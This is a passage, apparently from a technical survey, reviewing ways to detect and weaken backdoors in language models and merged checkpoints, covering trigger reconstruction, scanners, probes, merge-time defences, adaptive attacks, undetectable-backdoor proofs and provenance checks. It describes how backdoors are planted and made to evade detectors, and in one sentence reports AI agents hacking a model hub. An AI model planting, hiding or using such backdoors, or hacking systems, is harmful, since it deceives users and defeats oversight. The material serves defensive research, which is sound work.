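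Someone with the weights can search more cleverly, by repeatedly adjusting a piece of text to make the bad behaviour more likely. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested this on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed a tester who knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. Three search methods of this kind never found a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get round a model's refusals without any backdoor.

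Hughes and colleagues got better results with a cruder method. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts, one token at a time, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can realistically expect the list to include it only if the trigger is very short. Trying 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses, and trying every ordered pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

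The ranking is also of little use for testing a model with weak refusals. In one version of Llama 3.1, the median random token got the model to answer 53% of harmful requests, so a high score didn't indicate a trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway. That is a good reason to reject a checkpoint, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

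### Comparing a checkpoint with its base

People who merge models normally have the base model, which the tester in that study lacked, so they can look for behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a check of this kind for attacks in which a whole task, such as writing verse, triggers the model to insert particular content, such as the name of a country, into its responses.

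The check needs only queries to the checkpoint and the base model, along with the probabilities of their most likely next tokens. It starts from a fixed list of 141 tasks and keeps the three on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then samples 90 responses per task from each model and flags the checkpoint if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its responses but in none of the base model's.

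Sun and colleagues tried this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1. The check identified the right task in 56 of them and a wrong task in one. These totals understate how well it detects attacks that worked, because in about half of the models the planted content appeared in fewer than 60% of responses. It found 45 of the 53 attacks above that level. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, one in which the harmless phrase "make sure" had become common after fine-tuning.

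Comparison with the base model was essential for keeping false alarms down. When the researchers gave the second stage the right task but removed this comparison, it detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones. Running the second stage on all 141 tasks also caused false alarms, flagging 21 of the 30 clean models, because every extra task is another chance for a harmless phrase to look suspicious.

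The check can find only tasks on its list. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 models passed as clean. The check also did worse when the checkpoint had learned many harmless tasks, since these pushed the poisoned one off the three-task shortlist. With 20 harmless tasks in the training data, it identified the right task in 8 of 12 models, but with 40 or 100 it did so in at most two. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks brought the figure back to 8 but took more than three times as much computation. A merged model combines the effects of several rounds of fine-tuning, so it may be harder to check this way than the checkpoints that went into it, but the study didn't test merged models.

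### Reconstructing the trigger

If a tester can work out the trigger, confirming the backdoor is easy. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that tries to do this from the model files alone. It needs no clean data, no base model and no idea of what the backdoor does. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced the planted examples more readily than the ordinary ones. The scanner works in four steps:

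1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. Some of the output will be memorised training text.
2. Find the strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. Score each string as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model pay less attention to the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable, and change what it writes.
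4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers sharply.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models, each with a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence. It detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. One of the triggers it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

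The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

In the same study, the scanner detected 83% of poisoned versions of Llama 3.1, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two recent alternatives. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted output instead of the trigger, which works best when that output is a fixed string. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT misses poisoned models and flags clean ones when the models write code, because code has such a repetitive structure.

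Other laboratories have had less success with Microsoft's scanner. Sun and colleagues ran the released version on four models with text triggers, and it detected two. It flagged none of 18 models in which a whole task set off the behaviour, as expected, since those models have no trigger string to reconstruct. The scanner relies on memorised training data, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of it in their own backdoored model. These samples are small, but they suggest that 88% is too optimistic for backdoors in general.

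Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner as one of several defences. The scanner works best on triggers that lead to a fixed response and may miss other kinds, including those that developers insert to identify their own models.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to reconstruct, because there may be no particular string to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internal activity to recover such triggers, for example a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the tester already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

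It makes sense to scan each checkpoint before merging it, because merging scales down its task vector and may weaken the memorisation that the scanner relies on. The weakening is a guess, since Bullwinkel and colleagues did not scan merged models. The merged model should also be scanned, because the earlier scan would miss backdoors that become active only after merging.

### Inspecting weights and internal activity

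The largest effort to find backdoors inside models was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2019, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted its public leaderboard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights without running the model. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to a trigger.

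Weight analysis is fast and worked best on small models when the tester had reference models to compare with. It was much less effective on large models, where a backdoor's traces are statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion takes far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

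Researchers have also found accidental weaknesses that resemble planted backdoors, which they call natural trojans. An attacker may be able to exploit these too, so it is unclear whether a detector that flags one has raised a false alarm. Someone choosing checkpoints might want to reject the model, but it would be wrong to accuse its maker of sabotage.

Other methods look at a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Haselhorst and colleagues take a model they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The two models should then match on ordinary inputs but differ near the trigger, because the clean model was not trained on any prompts that reveal that part of the suspect model's behaviour.

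The method ranks groups of prompts by how much the two models disagree, and a person then reads the groups at the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on eight backdoored models, while random orderings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. The useful clues were often prompts related to the trigger rather than the trigger itself. The researchers had included a few groups of such prompts because they reasoned that any large collection would contain some. The method produces only a ranking, so it has no false-alarm rate, and a validation gate could not use it without someone to interpret the results.

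Some of the strongest results come from linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%, for probes that detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. According to the paper, this result may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors designed with a known probe in mind. In the TrojAI programme, probes averaged 93.5% on the same measure across backdoors in 40 language models, with averages ranging from 86.5% to 99.8% depending on how the backdoor had been trained.

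A probe and the detector that Chen and colleagues tried can both flag an attack while a model is in use, but neither can find an unknown trigger beforehand. The TrojAI researchers also needed examples with the real trigger to train their probes.

Detecting an active backdoor doesn't necessarily show how to switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models that switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not always control the change of language.

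In experiments by Sun and colleagues, testers who could only send queries identified the poisoned task more often than testers with full access to the weights, unless the latter also had clean models for comparison. Comparing outputs with the base model's put the poisoned task in the top three for 73 of 108 models, while comparing two kinds of internal activity did so for only 25 and 29. Both internal comparisons succeeded for all 108 when the researchers also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task. But in a small follow-up, the better of the two ranked the task first in clean models too, so it detected what a model had been trained on rather than whether the training was malicious.

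### Putting the model to a vote

The backdoor defence most similar to a validation gate is *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), which predates the language models discussed above. It has participants in federated learning vote on each new version of the shared model. After the server averages a round's changes into a candidate model, a randomly chosen group of participants tests it on their private data. If enough of them object, the server discards the candidate and keeps the previous model.

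Besides overall accuracy, each voter counts the candidate's mistakes in every class of image and compares them with the mistakes of recently accepted models. Suppose a voter has 1,000 pictures of cats and 1,000 of lorries, and the old model gets 50 of each wrong. If the candidate gets 80 cats and 20 lorries wrong, its accuracy is still 95%, so a gate that uses only accuracy would miss the change. The class-by-class comparison shows that the error rate for cats has risen from 5% to 8%.

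Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on two image datasets, one showing everyday objects and animals, the other handwritten characters. It detected up to 100% of the poisoned updates, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. The voters had no images that would trigger the backdoor, so they were detecting its side effects on ordinary images. The detection rate stayed high when the attacker knew about the defence and tested the poisoned update before submitting it.

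These results depend on several assumptions. Most participants in each round must be honest, because malicious ones can vote to accept a poisoned model or reject a clean one. The attacker must not know the voters' data, and the data must vary from one voter to another. There must also be a series of earlier models to show how much the error rates normally change.

Voting helps only if individual voters have a reasonable chance of noticing a poisoned update. Suppose nine honest voters decide by simple majority and their judgments are independent. If each has a 60% chance of noticing the poisoned update, the majority rejects it 73% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, this falls to 10%. Lowering the number of votes needed for rejection would catch more poisoned updates but also reject more honest ones.

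A vote would probably be weakest against the edge-case backdoors that Wang and colleagues studied, if no honest participant has any of the rare inputs those backdoors target. Participants could then detect the backdoor only through its side effects on other inputs. BadMerging's side effects barely showed in overall accuracy, though comparing classes might have revealed more.

The idea would also need some adjustment for ordinary merging. Someone who merges public checkpoints once has no earlier merges to compare with, and may not know anyone else with suitable data. A false alarm also does more harm in a merge, where it could permanently exclude a useful checkpoint, than in federated learning, where it wastes one round out of many.

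### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub has 10,000 candidate checkpoints and 5 of them have backdoors. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate scans them all:

| | Checkpoints | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 5 | 4.75 |
| Clean | 9,995 | 199.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 205 |

About 5 of the 205 flagged checkpoints are backdoored, so a flagged checkpoint has only a 2.3% chance of being backdoored. That is 46 times the chance for a checkpoint picked at random, but it isn't enough to accuse anybody. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, both would flag about 4.5 backdoored and 4 clean checkpoints. The errors probably would not be independent, because whatever is odd about a clean model could easily set off both detectors.

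The same numbers look better to someone who only wants to choose checkpoints for a merge. Rejecting everything the detector flags discards 2% of the clean checkpoints and reduces the share of bad ones from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 39,000. If suitable replacements are easy to find, the user doesn't need to investigate the alarms. A user with 12 clean candidates has a 22% chance of losing at least one to a false alarm, which is usually acceptable.

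Researchers haven't tested enough clean models to show that real detectors have false-alarm rates this low. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound, Microsoft's result of no alarms on 13 clean models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 21%, or about 2,100 false alarms on the imaginary hub. Localize-and-Detect's one alarm on 30 clean models is compatible with a rate of up to 15%, or about 1,500 false alarms. Establishing a rate below 2% would require roughly 150 clean models with no alarms. Those models would also have to resemble the ones on the hub, whose makers have fine-tuned them for many unusual purposes.

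The detection rate is uncertain too, because it applies only to backdoors like those in the test. If all 5 bad checkpoints had backdoors of a kind the detector wasn't built for, it might find none of them, and the number of alarms would be almost the same.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better engineering may improve all these rates, but detection has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense.

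They consider classifiers with two possible answers, +1 and −1. An honest training method produces a classifier *h*. The attacker's method produces a classifier *h*′ together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input and alter it very slightly so that *h*′ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*,

| Pr[*D* flags *h*′] − Pr[*D* flags *h*] | is negligible

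A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer. The detection rate of any efficient test is therefore practically equal to its false-alarm rate. An efficient test that flagged 95% of these backdoored models would also flag about 95% of the clean ones.

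Goldwasser and colleagues prove different results depending on what the tester can see. A tester with query access can submit inputs and see the model's answers. For this case, they prove that any classifier can be backdoored so that even a tester who can query both the original and the backdoored version cannot feasibly find a single input on which the two differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. These are codes that the holder of a secret key can produce easily and nobody else can forge. The theorem applies to every validation gate that relies on a model's answers, whatever inputs the gate uses.

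A tester with full access also sees the weights. The theorem for this case is stronger, because the backdoor stays undetectable even if the tester has the training data. But it covers only two simple kinds of model, in which random numbers determine much of the network and the attacker tampers with those numbers. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the full-access result to networks trained by any method, provided the maker obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program to make it very hard to understand without changing what it does, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets.

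| Result | What the tester sees | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, query access | Answers only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | Weights and training data | Two simple kinds built on random features | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Architecture and weights | Any neural network that its maker obfuscates | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist |

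Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a version for language models, which requires a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text. They call their constructions "purely theoretical".

These theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that every backdoor is undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found 36 backdoors. The query-access theorem has the widest scope, but it doesn't rule out detecting a backdoor from the weights, which anyone merging models has. The full-access theorems don't cover language models fine-tuned in the usual way and published without obfuscation.

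The 2024 result is particularly far from ordinary merging. Its claim is that a backdoored obfuscated network looks like an honest obfuscated one, so a cautious user could refuse anything obfuscated. Such a network would probably be useless in a merge anyway. The merge formula requires the same layers as the base model, and a network converted into a logical circuit and back, as this method does, would presumably no longer have them.

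If the cryptographic assumption holds, the theorems imply that no efficient check that uses only a model's answers can certify that an arbitrary classifier has no backdoor. A clean scan is evidence against the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to neutralise even an undetectable backdoor, such as adding random noise to every input before it reaches the model. This can work if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker's inputs differ from ordinary ones, though too much noise would make the model useless. Further training is less reliable, because they proved that some of their backdoors survive it.

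## Merging methods that weaken backdoors

Changing how a merge combines checkpoints can make a backdoor in any of them less likely to survive, even if no one has found it. Plain averaging is the simplest defence of this kind, but it often fails against attacks designed for merging. Researchers have since proposed methods that reset, subtract, swap or shrink parts of what the checkpoints contribute.

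The right comparison for these methods is the same merge without the defence, because an ordinary merge often weakens a backdoor by itself. Clean accuracy matters as much as the attack success rate, because resetting every weight to the base model's value would remove any backdoor that fine-tuning had added, but also everything else the checkpoints had learned.

### Resetting suspicious weights

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, propose a method called Defense-Aware Merging, or DAM. It returns selected weights to their base values, on the assumption that the base model is clean. It works like this:

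1. Merge the checkpoints, and adjust the merging coefficients so that the merged model gives confident answers on unlabelled images from each task.
2. For each task, compute a small change to the images that imitates the effect of a trigger.
3. Learn a mask, which sets how much of each fine-tuning change to keep, by reducing the model's loss on both the ordinary and the altered images.
4. Repeat these steps, then merge the masked task vectors.

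The second step substitutes for knowing the trigger. Yang and colleagues assume that the weights most sensitive to these artificial changes also carry the backdoor.

One DAM experiment merged six CLIP image classifiers, two of which had backdoors from a published attack called TrojViT. The most informative comparison is with Concrete, a merging method that learns a mask similar to DAM's but only to improve performance. On the two backdoored tasks, the average attack success rate was 70.8% with Concrete and 64.5% with DAM. Average accuracy on all six tasks was 85.9% with Concrete and 85.2% with DAM. With four backdoored checkpoints, DAM reduced the success rate on their tasks from 44.5% to 34.0%, again losing less than a point of accuracy.

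The averages combine very different results on the two backdoored tasks, both of which involve satellite images. On one, the success rate with DAM was 43.4%, close to the 42.1% that the trigger achieved on a clean specialist. On the other, it was still 85.6%, compared with 24.4% for a clean specialist, so most of that backdoor survived.

### Subtracting a known backdoor

If adding a backdoor vector strengthens an attack, subtracting a similar one might weaken it. The defender doesn't know the attacker's vector, so Pawlak and colleagues propose making a substitute. The defender fine-tunes two checkpoints on any convenient dataset, one clean and one with a simple backdoor triggered by a white square. They then subtract a fraction of the resulting backdoor vector during the merge.

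Suppose the attacker's backdoor shifts three of the merged model's weights by (0.4, 0.3, 0), and the defender's vector is (0.4, 0, 0.2). Subtracting half of the defender's vector leaves shifts of (0.2, 0.3, −0.1). The first shift is halved, the second is unchanged, and the third damages a weight the attacker had not changed. The method therefore depends on how much the two vectors overlap.

Pawlak and colleagues tested subtracting the white-square vector on merges of one backdoored and nine clean image classifiers for the same task. Subtracting 0.3 times the vector reduced BadMerging's success rate from 27.3% to 20.7% on one dataset and from 84.0% to 66.8% on another. Subtracting 0.5 times the vector reduced the rates to 11.1% and 50.7%, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points in both cases. They call the method a simple baseline for further research, not a final solution.

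In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found a much larger loss of accuracy. They merged classifiers for six different tasks, and subtraction reduced BadMerging's success rate from 98.4% to 64.2% but average clean accuracy from 63.6% to 42.9%. The number of clean checkpoints for the same task may explain part of the difference. Pawlak and colleagues note that adding clean task vectors can offset the damage from subtraction, and their merges included nine clean vectors for the task they measured.

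### Swapping modules between checkpoints

Averaging takes a fraction of every weight from every checkpoint, while module switching takes each module whole from a single checkpoint. A module can be, for example, one of the six weight matrices in each layer of a language model. In effect, each module has a merging coefficient of 1 for one checkpoint and 0 for the rest.

Merging could disrupt a backdoor that needs several modules to work together, such as one layer to detect the trigger and the next to respond. Averaging such a checkpoint equally with a clean one halves each layer's contribution, which leaves a quarter of the effect (0.5 × 0.5). Taking the two layers from different checkpoints removes the effect because one of the steps is missing.

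Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, prove a related result for two-layer linear networks, ignoring a small second-order term. For any input, let *a* be the difference in output caused by the two checkpoints' different first layers, and *b* the difference caused by their second layers. The average's total distance from the two checkpoints' outputs is ‖*a* + *b*‖, while a switched model's is ‖*a*‖ + ‖*b*‖. By the triangle inequality, the second is never smaller:

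‖*a* + *b*‖ ≤ ‖*a*‖ + ‖*b*‖

A switched model is therefore at least as far from its backdoored parents as the averaged model is. But moving away from the parents could also remove useful skills, so the theorem doesn't replace testing.

For real networks, Li and colleagues first run an evolutionary search for a good arrangement of modules. The search needs no data because it scores each arrangement by its structure alone, penalising connected modules that come from the same checkpoint. The defender can apply the arrangement to the checkpoints in more than one way. With two checkpoints, for example, swapping their roles gives a second candidate merge, and the defender has to choose between them.

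#### Choosing a candidate without using accuracy

The choice requires 20 to 50 clean samples per class. A normal validation gate would count how many of them each candidate classifies correctly. Li and colleagues instead compare the candidates' features, the lists of numbers that a network computes just before choosing an answer:

1. For each class, start from a random input and adjust it until the model predicts that class. Do this for every original checkpoint and for their plain average.
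2. Compare the features of these artificial inputs with those of clean samples from other classes. The class with the largest difference is the suspected target of the attack.
3. Use the average model's features for that class's artificial input as a reference for what the backdoor looks like.
4. Run clean samples from the other classes through each candidate, and pick the candidate whose features are furthest from the reference.

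The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features, averaged over the samples. Suppose two candidates both classify 96 of 100 film reviews correctly, but their average distances from the reference are 0.9 and 0.6. They would tie under an accuracy gate, but this method picks the first because its features look less like the suspected backdoor.

None of the clean samples contains the trigger, so the distance is indirect evidence that depends on the artificial input activating something similar to the real backdoor. In most tests, but not all, the method picked the candidate with the lowest attack success rate.

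#### Results

Li and colleagues tested small language models fine-tuned as text classifiers, along with several kinds of image classifier. These results, in per cent, are for pairs of RoBERTa-large models that classify film reviews. Where both models had backdoors, the attack success rate is the average for the two.

| Models merged | Attack success, plain average | Attack success, module switching | Clean accuracy, plain average | Clean accuracy, module switching |
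|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and BadNet | 39.3 | 12.2 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| BadNet and InsertSent | 31.9 | 22.0 | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| BadNet and LWS | 62.2 | 40.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 |

When both models had a backdoor, the backdoors were far from eliminated, though accuracy barely changed. On image classifiers, the success rate for one pair of attacks fell from 39.6% to 18.5%, while accuracy fell from 99.0% to 98.7%. For another pair, plain averaging had already reduced the rate to 12.2%, close to a clean model's 10%, leaving little room for improvement.

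Li and colleagues report that switching worked better than averaging even when both checkpoints had the same backdoor and each could supply the part that the other lacked. One possible reason is that separate training runs rarely put a backdoor in exactly the same modules.

### Adding an anti-backdoor task vector

Zhu and colleagues repair the merged model by blending it with one more checkpoint, which they train to resist backdoors. Their method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), has four steps:

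1. Separate the merged model's features into a part that helps it identify images correctly and a part that doesn't.
2. Learn an addition to the images that strongly changes the second part but leaves the first alone. This stands in for the unknown trigger.
3. Train a checkpoint to give the right answers on images with and without the addition, including when its features are blended with the merged model's.
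4. Blend the task vectors of the merged model and the new checkpoint.

The final weights are

base weights + (1 − α) × merged task vector + α × anti-backdoor task vector

where α sets the strength of the repair. The factor 1 − α also scales down everything in the original merge, so the method includes some ordinary dilution.

Training on blended features makes sense only if they resemble the features of a model with blended weights. Zhu and colleagues give a bound on the difference:

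difference in features ≤ α(1 − α) × *C* × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² / 2

Here *C* limits how sharply the features curve along the path between the two models' weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Like the bound on the loss of an averaged model, this bound is small when θ₁ and θ₂ are close together.

In the six-task merge, LFPM reduced BadMerging's success rate from 98.4% to 0.5%. Against LoBAM, an attack on checkpoints fine-tuned by a method that trains far fewer weights, the rate fell from 86.1% to 3.8%. Average clean accuracy fell by 5.0 points in the first test and 3.9 in the second.

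The loss of accuracy varied by type of image. In the BadMerging test, accuracy on everyday images was unchanged at 68.0%, but it fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on road signs. Zhu and colleagues trained the anti-backdoor checkpoint on 10,000 general images from ImageNet, and training on these may not protect specialised skills. A validation gate that compared merges by accuracy would reject the repaired model in favour of the backdoored one.

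### Shrinking suspicious parts of an image generator

Defences for classifiers don't transfer directly to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A backdoor can make such a model produce an image chosen by the attacker when the starting noise contains a trigger. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for merges of these models. The defender needs a trusted base model and a few clean images, which don't have to be labelled. The experiments used eight small photographs of objects and animals, or four portraits.

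1. Divide each checkpoint's task vector into blocks. For each block, compare the merged model with and without that block's contribution, on clean inputs and on inputs with four standard kinds of disturbance.
2. Repeat the comparison with the checkpoints mixed in different proportions.
3. Give a block a high risk score if its effect grows under disturbance and stays similar as the proportions change. Lower the score if removing the block makes the model worse at removing noise from clean images.
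4. Reduce the merging coefficients of high-risk blocks.
5. Try several strengths of reduction, and keep the strongest that raises the loss on clean images by no more than 2%.

If a block has a coefficient of 0.5 and a risk score of 0.8, the full reduction lowers the coefficient to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. The method doesn't add the 0.4 it removed to the other checkpoint's coefficient, since that checkpoint might have a backdoor too. In one case where both checkpoints had backdoors, rescaling the coefficients to add up to 1 again brought the attack's success rate back to 100%.

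The last step is a validation gate, but it limits how far the defence may go instead of looking for the backdoor.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested 14 merges of two checkpoints, covering four attacks and two image datasets. Plain averaging eliminated the backdoor in 10 merges. In the other four, the attack success rates after averaging were 100%, 100%, 48% and 0.2%, and DiffSafeMerge reduced all four to zero. Each zero was measured on 3,072 generated images for one dataset or 768 for the other, so at 95% confidence the true rates could be as high as about 0.1% or 0.5%, respectively.

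An ordinary quality check would probably have caught the two merges in which the backdoor worked 100% of the time. They scored about 430 on FID, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, while most other merges on that dataset scored about 50. DiffSafeMerge brought their scores down to between 50 and 60. But a quality check can miss a working backdoor. When the researchers combined the same checkpoints by training a new model to imitate them, the result scored about 62 and the backdoor still worked 99% of the time.

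The defence sometimes made images worse. In one portrait merge where averaging had already removed the backdoor, it raised FID from 248 to 340.

It is also unclear how much the risk scores contribute. In one of the two cases the researchers used to tune the method, shrinking all the blocks equally also eliminated the backdoor, with slightly better image quality than DiffSafeMerge. Shrinking randomly chosen blocks worked too, though quality varied. The method is also hard to rely on because using more data can make it fail. In the same case, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with 16 clean images instead of 8, but never with 4.

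### What each method requires

The tests used different models, attacks and merges, so their success rates don't show which defence is best. The requirements are easier to compare:

| Defence | What the defender needs besides the checkpoints | Reported cost | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | Unlabelled images from every task and a clean base model | 35 minutes on one graphics processor for six checkpoints | Two attacks on image classifiers, plus BadMerging |
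| Backdoor-vector subtraction | The base model and any dataset on which to train a clean and a backdoored checkpoint | Training those two checkpoints, then one subtraction | BadMerging and stronger attacks by the same researchers, with LoBAM added in the later test |
| Module switching | 20–50 clean samples per class | 2.6 hours of search per architecture for two checkpoints, then 16 seconds per merge and under a minute to choose a candidate | Four attacks on text and five on images |
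| LFPM | A general set of labelled images (10,000 in the tests) and the base model | Training one extra checkpoint | BadMerging, LoBAM and an adapted attack |
| DiffSafeMerge | A trusted base model and a few unlabelled clean images | Many test runs of the merged model, but no training | Four attacks on image generators, plus an adapted attack |

Several of these methods rely on a clean base model, either as a safe fallback or as an example of normal behaviour, so they offer little protection if the base model already contains the backdoor. Module switching doesn't use the base model, but it also can't remove a backdoor that every checkpoint inherited from that model.

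### Attackers who expect the defence

A defence that works on existing attacks may fail against an attacker who knows about it, as plain averaging did against backdoors designed to survive it. A convincing test therefore needs an attack adapted to the defence.

In the most informative test of this kind, Zhu and colleagues designed an attack to counter both main ideas behind LFPM. It succeeded 99.96% of the time on the undefended merge and 2.4% of the time with LFPM, compared with 0.5% for the original BadMerging attack against LFPM. LFPM lowered average clean accuracy from 62.7% to 57.1%. The adapted attack did better against other defences on the same merge, succeeding 80.1% of the time against backdoor-vector subtraction and 18.1% against a general training method that had limited BadMerging to 4.4%.

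Li and colleagues tested module switching against an attacker who knows the arrangement of modules and puts the backdoor only in the modules that the defender will take. They switched to a different arrangement and report that the defense remained effective. Three arrangements from different random starting points agreed on only 10 of 144 modules, so knowing one reveals little about the others. The protection depends on keeping the arrangement secret, which conflicts with the convenience of letting anyone reuse an arrangement for every model with the same architecture. Merging with a published arrangement saves the 2.6-hour search but lets an attacker learn which modules the defender will take.

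The DiffSafeMerge paper tests an attacker who knows how the method calculates risk scores. The attack's success rate stayed at zero, while FID rose from 49.6 to 52.5. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the method unless the adapted backdoor would have survived an ordinary merge, and most of the backdoors in the study did not survive one.

Yang and colleagues tested DAM against BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging in general but not to evade DAM. Adding BadMerging raised the average attack success rate across six tasks by 0.6 percentage points with two backdoored checkpoints and by 1.1 with four. Even if the whole increase came from a single task, the rate on that task would have risen by only about 3.5 or 6.3 points. An attack designed specifically to evade DAM might succeed more often.

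Backdoor-vector subtraction has the weakest record. Pawlak and colleagues tested it against their own stronger attack, which they built to survive merging, not to evade subtraction. Subtracting 0.3 times the white-square vector lowered the attack's success rate only from 97.2% to 94.7% on one dataset and from 99.99% to 99.8% on the other.

In all these tests, the people who proposed the defence also designed or chose the attack. An independent attacker might find a weakness they overlooked, so a low success rate for one adapted attack does not rule out a higher rate for other attacks.

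### Evidence from language models

None of the five studies tested its defence on a large language model that writes text. The language models in the module-switching study only sorted text into a few categories. DAM, backdoor-vector subtraction and LFPM were tested on image classifiers based on CLIP, and DiffSafeMerge applies only to image generators.

Some of the methods would need substantial changes to work on large language models. Module switching looks for a suspicious class by testing each possible answer in turn, which is practical for classifying reviews as positive or negative but not for generating free-form text. DAM measures how confident a model is when choosing from a fixed list of classes. Subtraction could need the least change because its arithmetic is the same for any model, but nobody has shown that backdoor vectors in large language models overlap enough for it to work.

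Pawlak and colleagues cite *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024), a defence for language models that uses conflicts between task vectors to counteract a backdoor. Arora and colleagues also tested plain averaging on language models, but only against older attacks. A defence would have to withstand Merge Hijacking and RogueMerge, which were built for merged language models, but none of the five studies tested against either.

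## Tracing where a checkpoint came from

A user can refuse a checkpoint without finding a backdoor in it. For example, they can accept only checkpoints from publishers they trust, which would stop an anonymous attacker however well the backdoor is hidden. This works only if the user can tell where a checkpoint came from. Provenance is the record of who made a checkpoint, from what, and whether anyone has altered it since. It leaves open how the checkpoint behaves, which is a separate question with its own evidence:

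| Question | Evidence that can help answer it |
|---|---|
| Who published this file? | A digital signature that identifies the publisher |
| Has the file changed? | A hash that someone recorded earlier |
| What did its maker build it from? | A model card, a merge recipe, a bill of materials or a comparison of weights |
| How does it behave? | Validation, safety tests and searches for backdoors |

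### Hashes, pinned versions and signatures

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. Two people can therefore confirm that they have the same 15-gigabyte checkpoint by comparing their codes.

A repository's name doesn't identify a checkpoint this precisely, because the owner can replace the files at any time. Careful users "pin" a version by recording its exact identifier and hash and downloading only that version. Pinning protects a merge from later changes but not from a backdoor that was already there. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, explains that a recorded hash can show that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded it, but not that they were originally the right bytes.

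A digital signature also links a file to its publisher. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed that exact file. If someone alters the file on the hub, the check fails. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026, so the risk is realistic.

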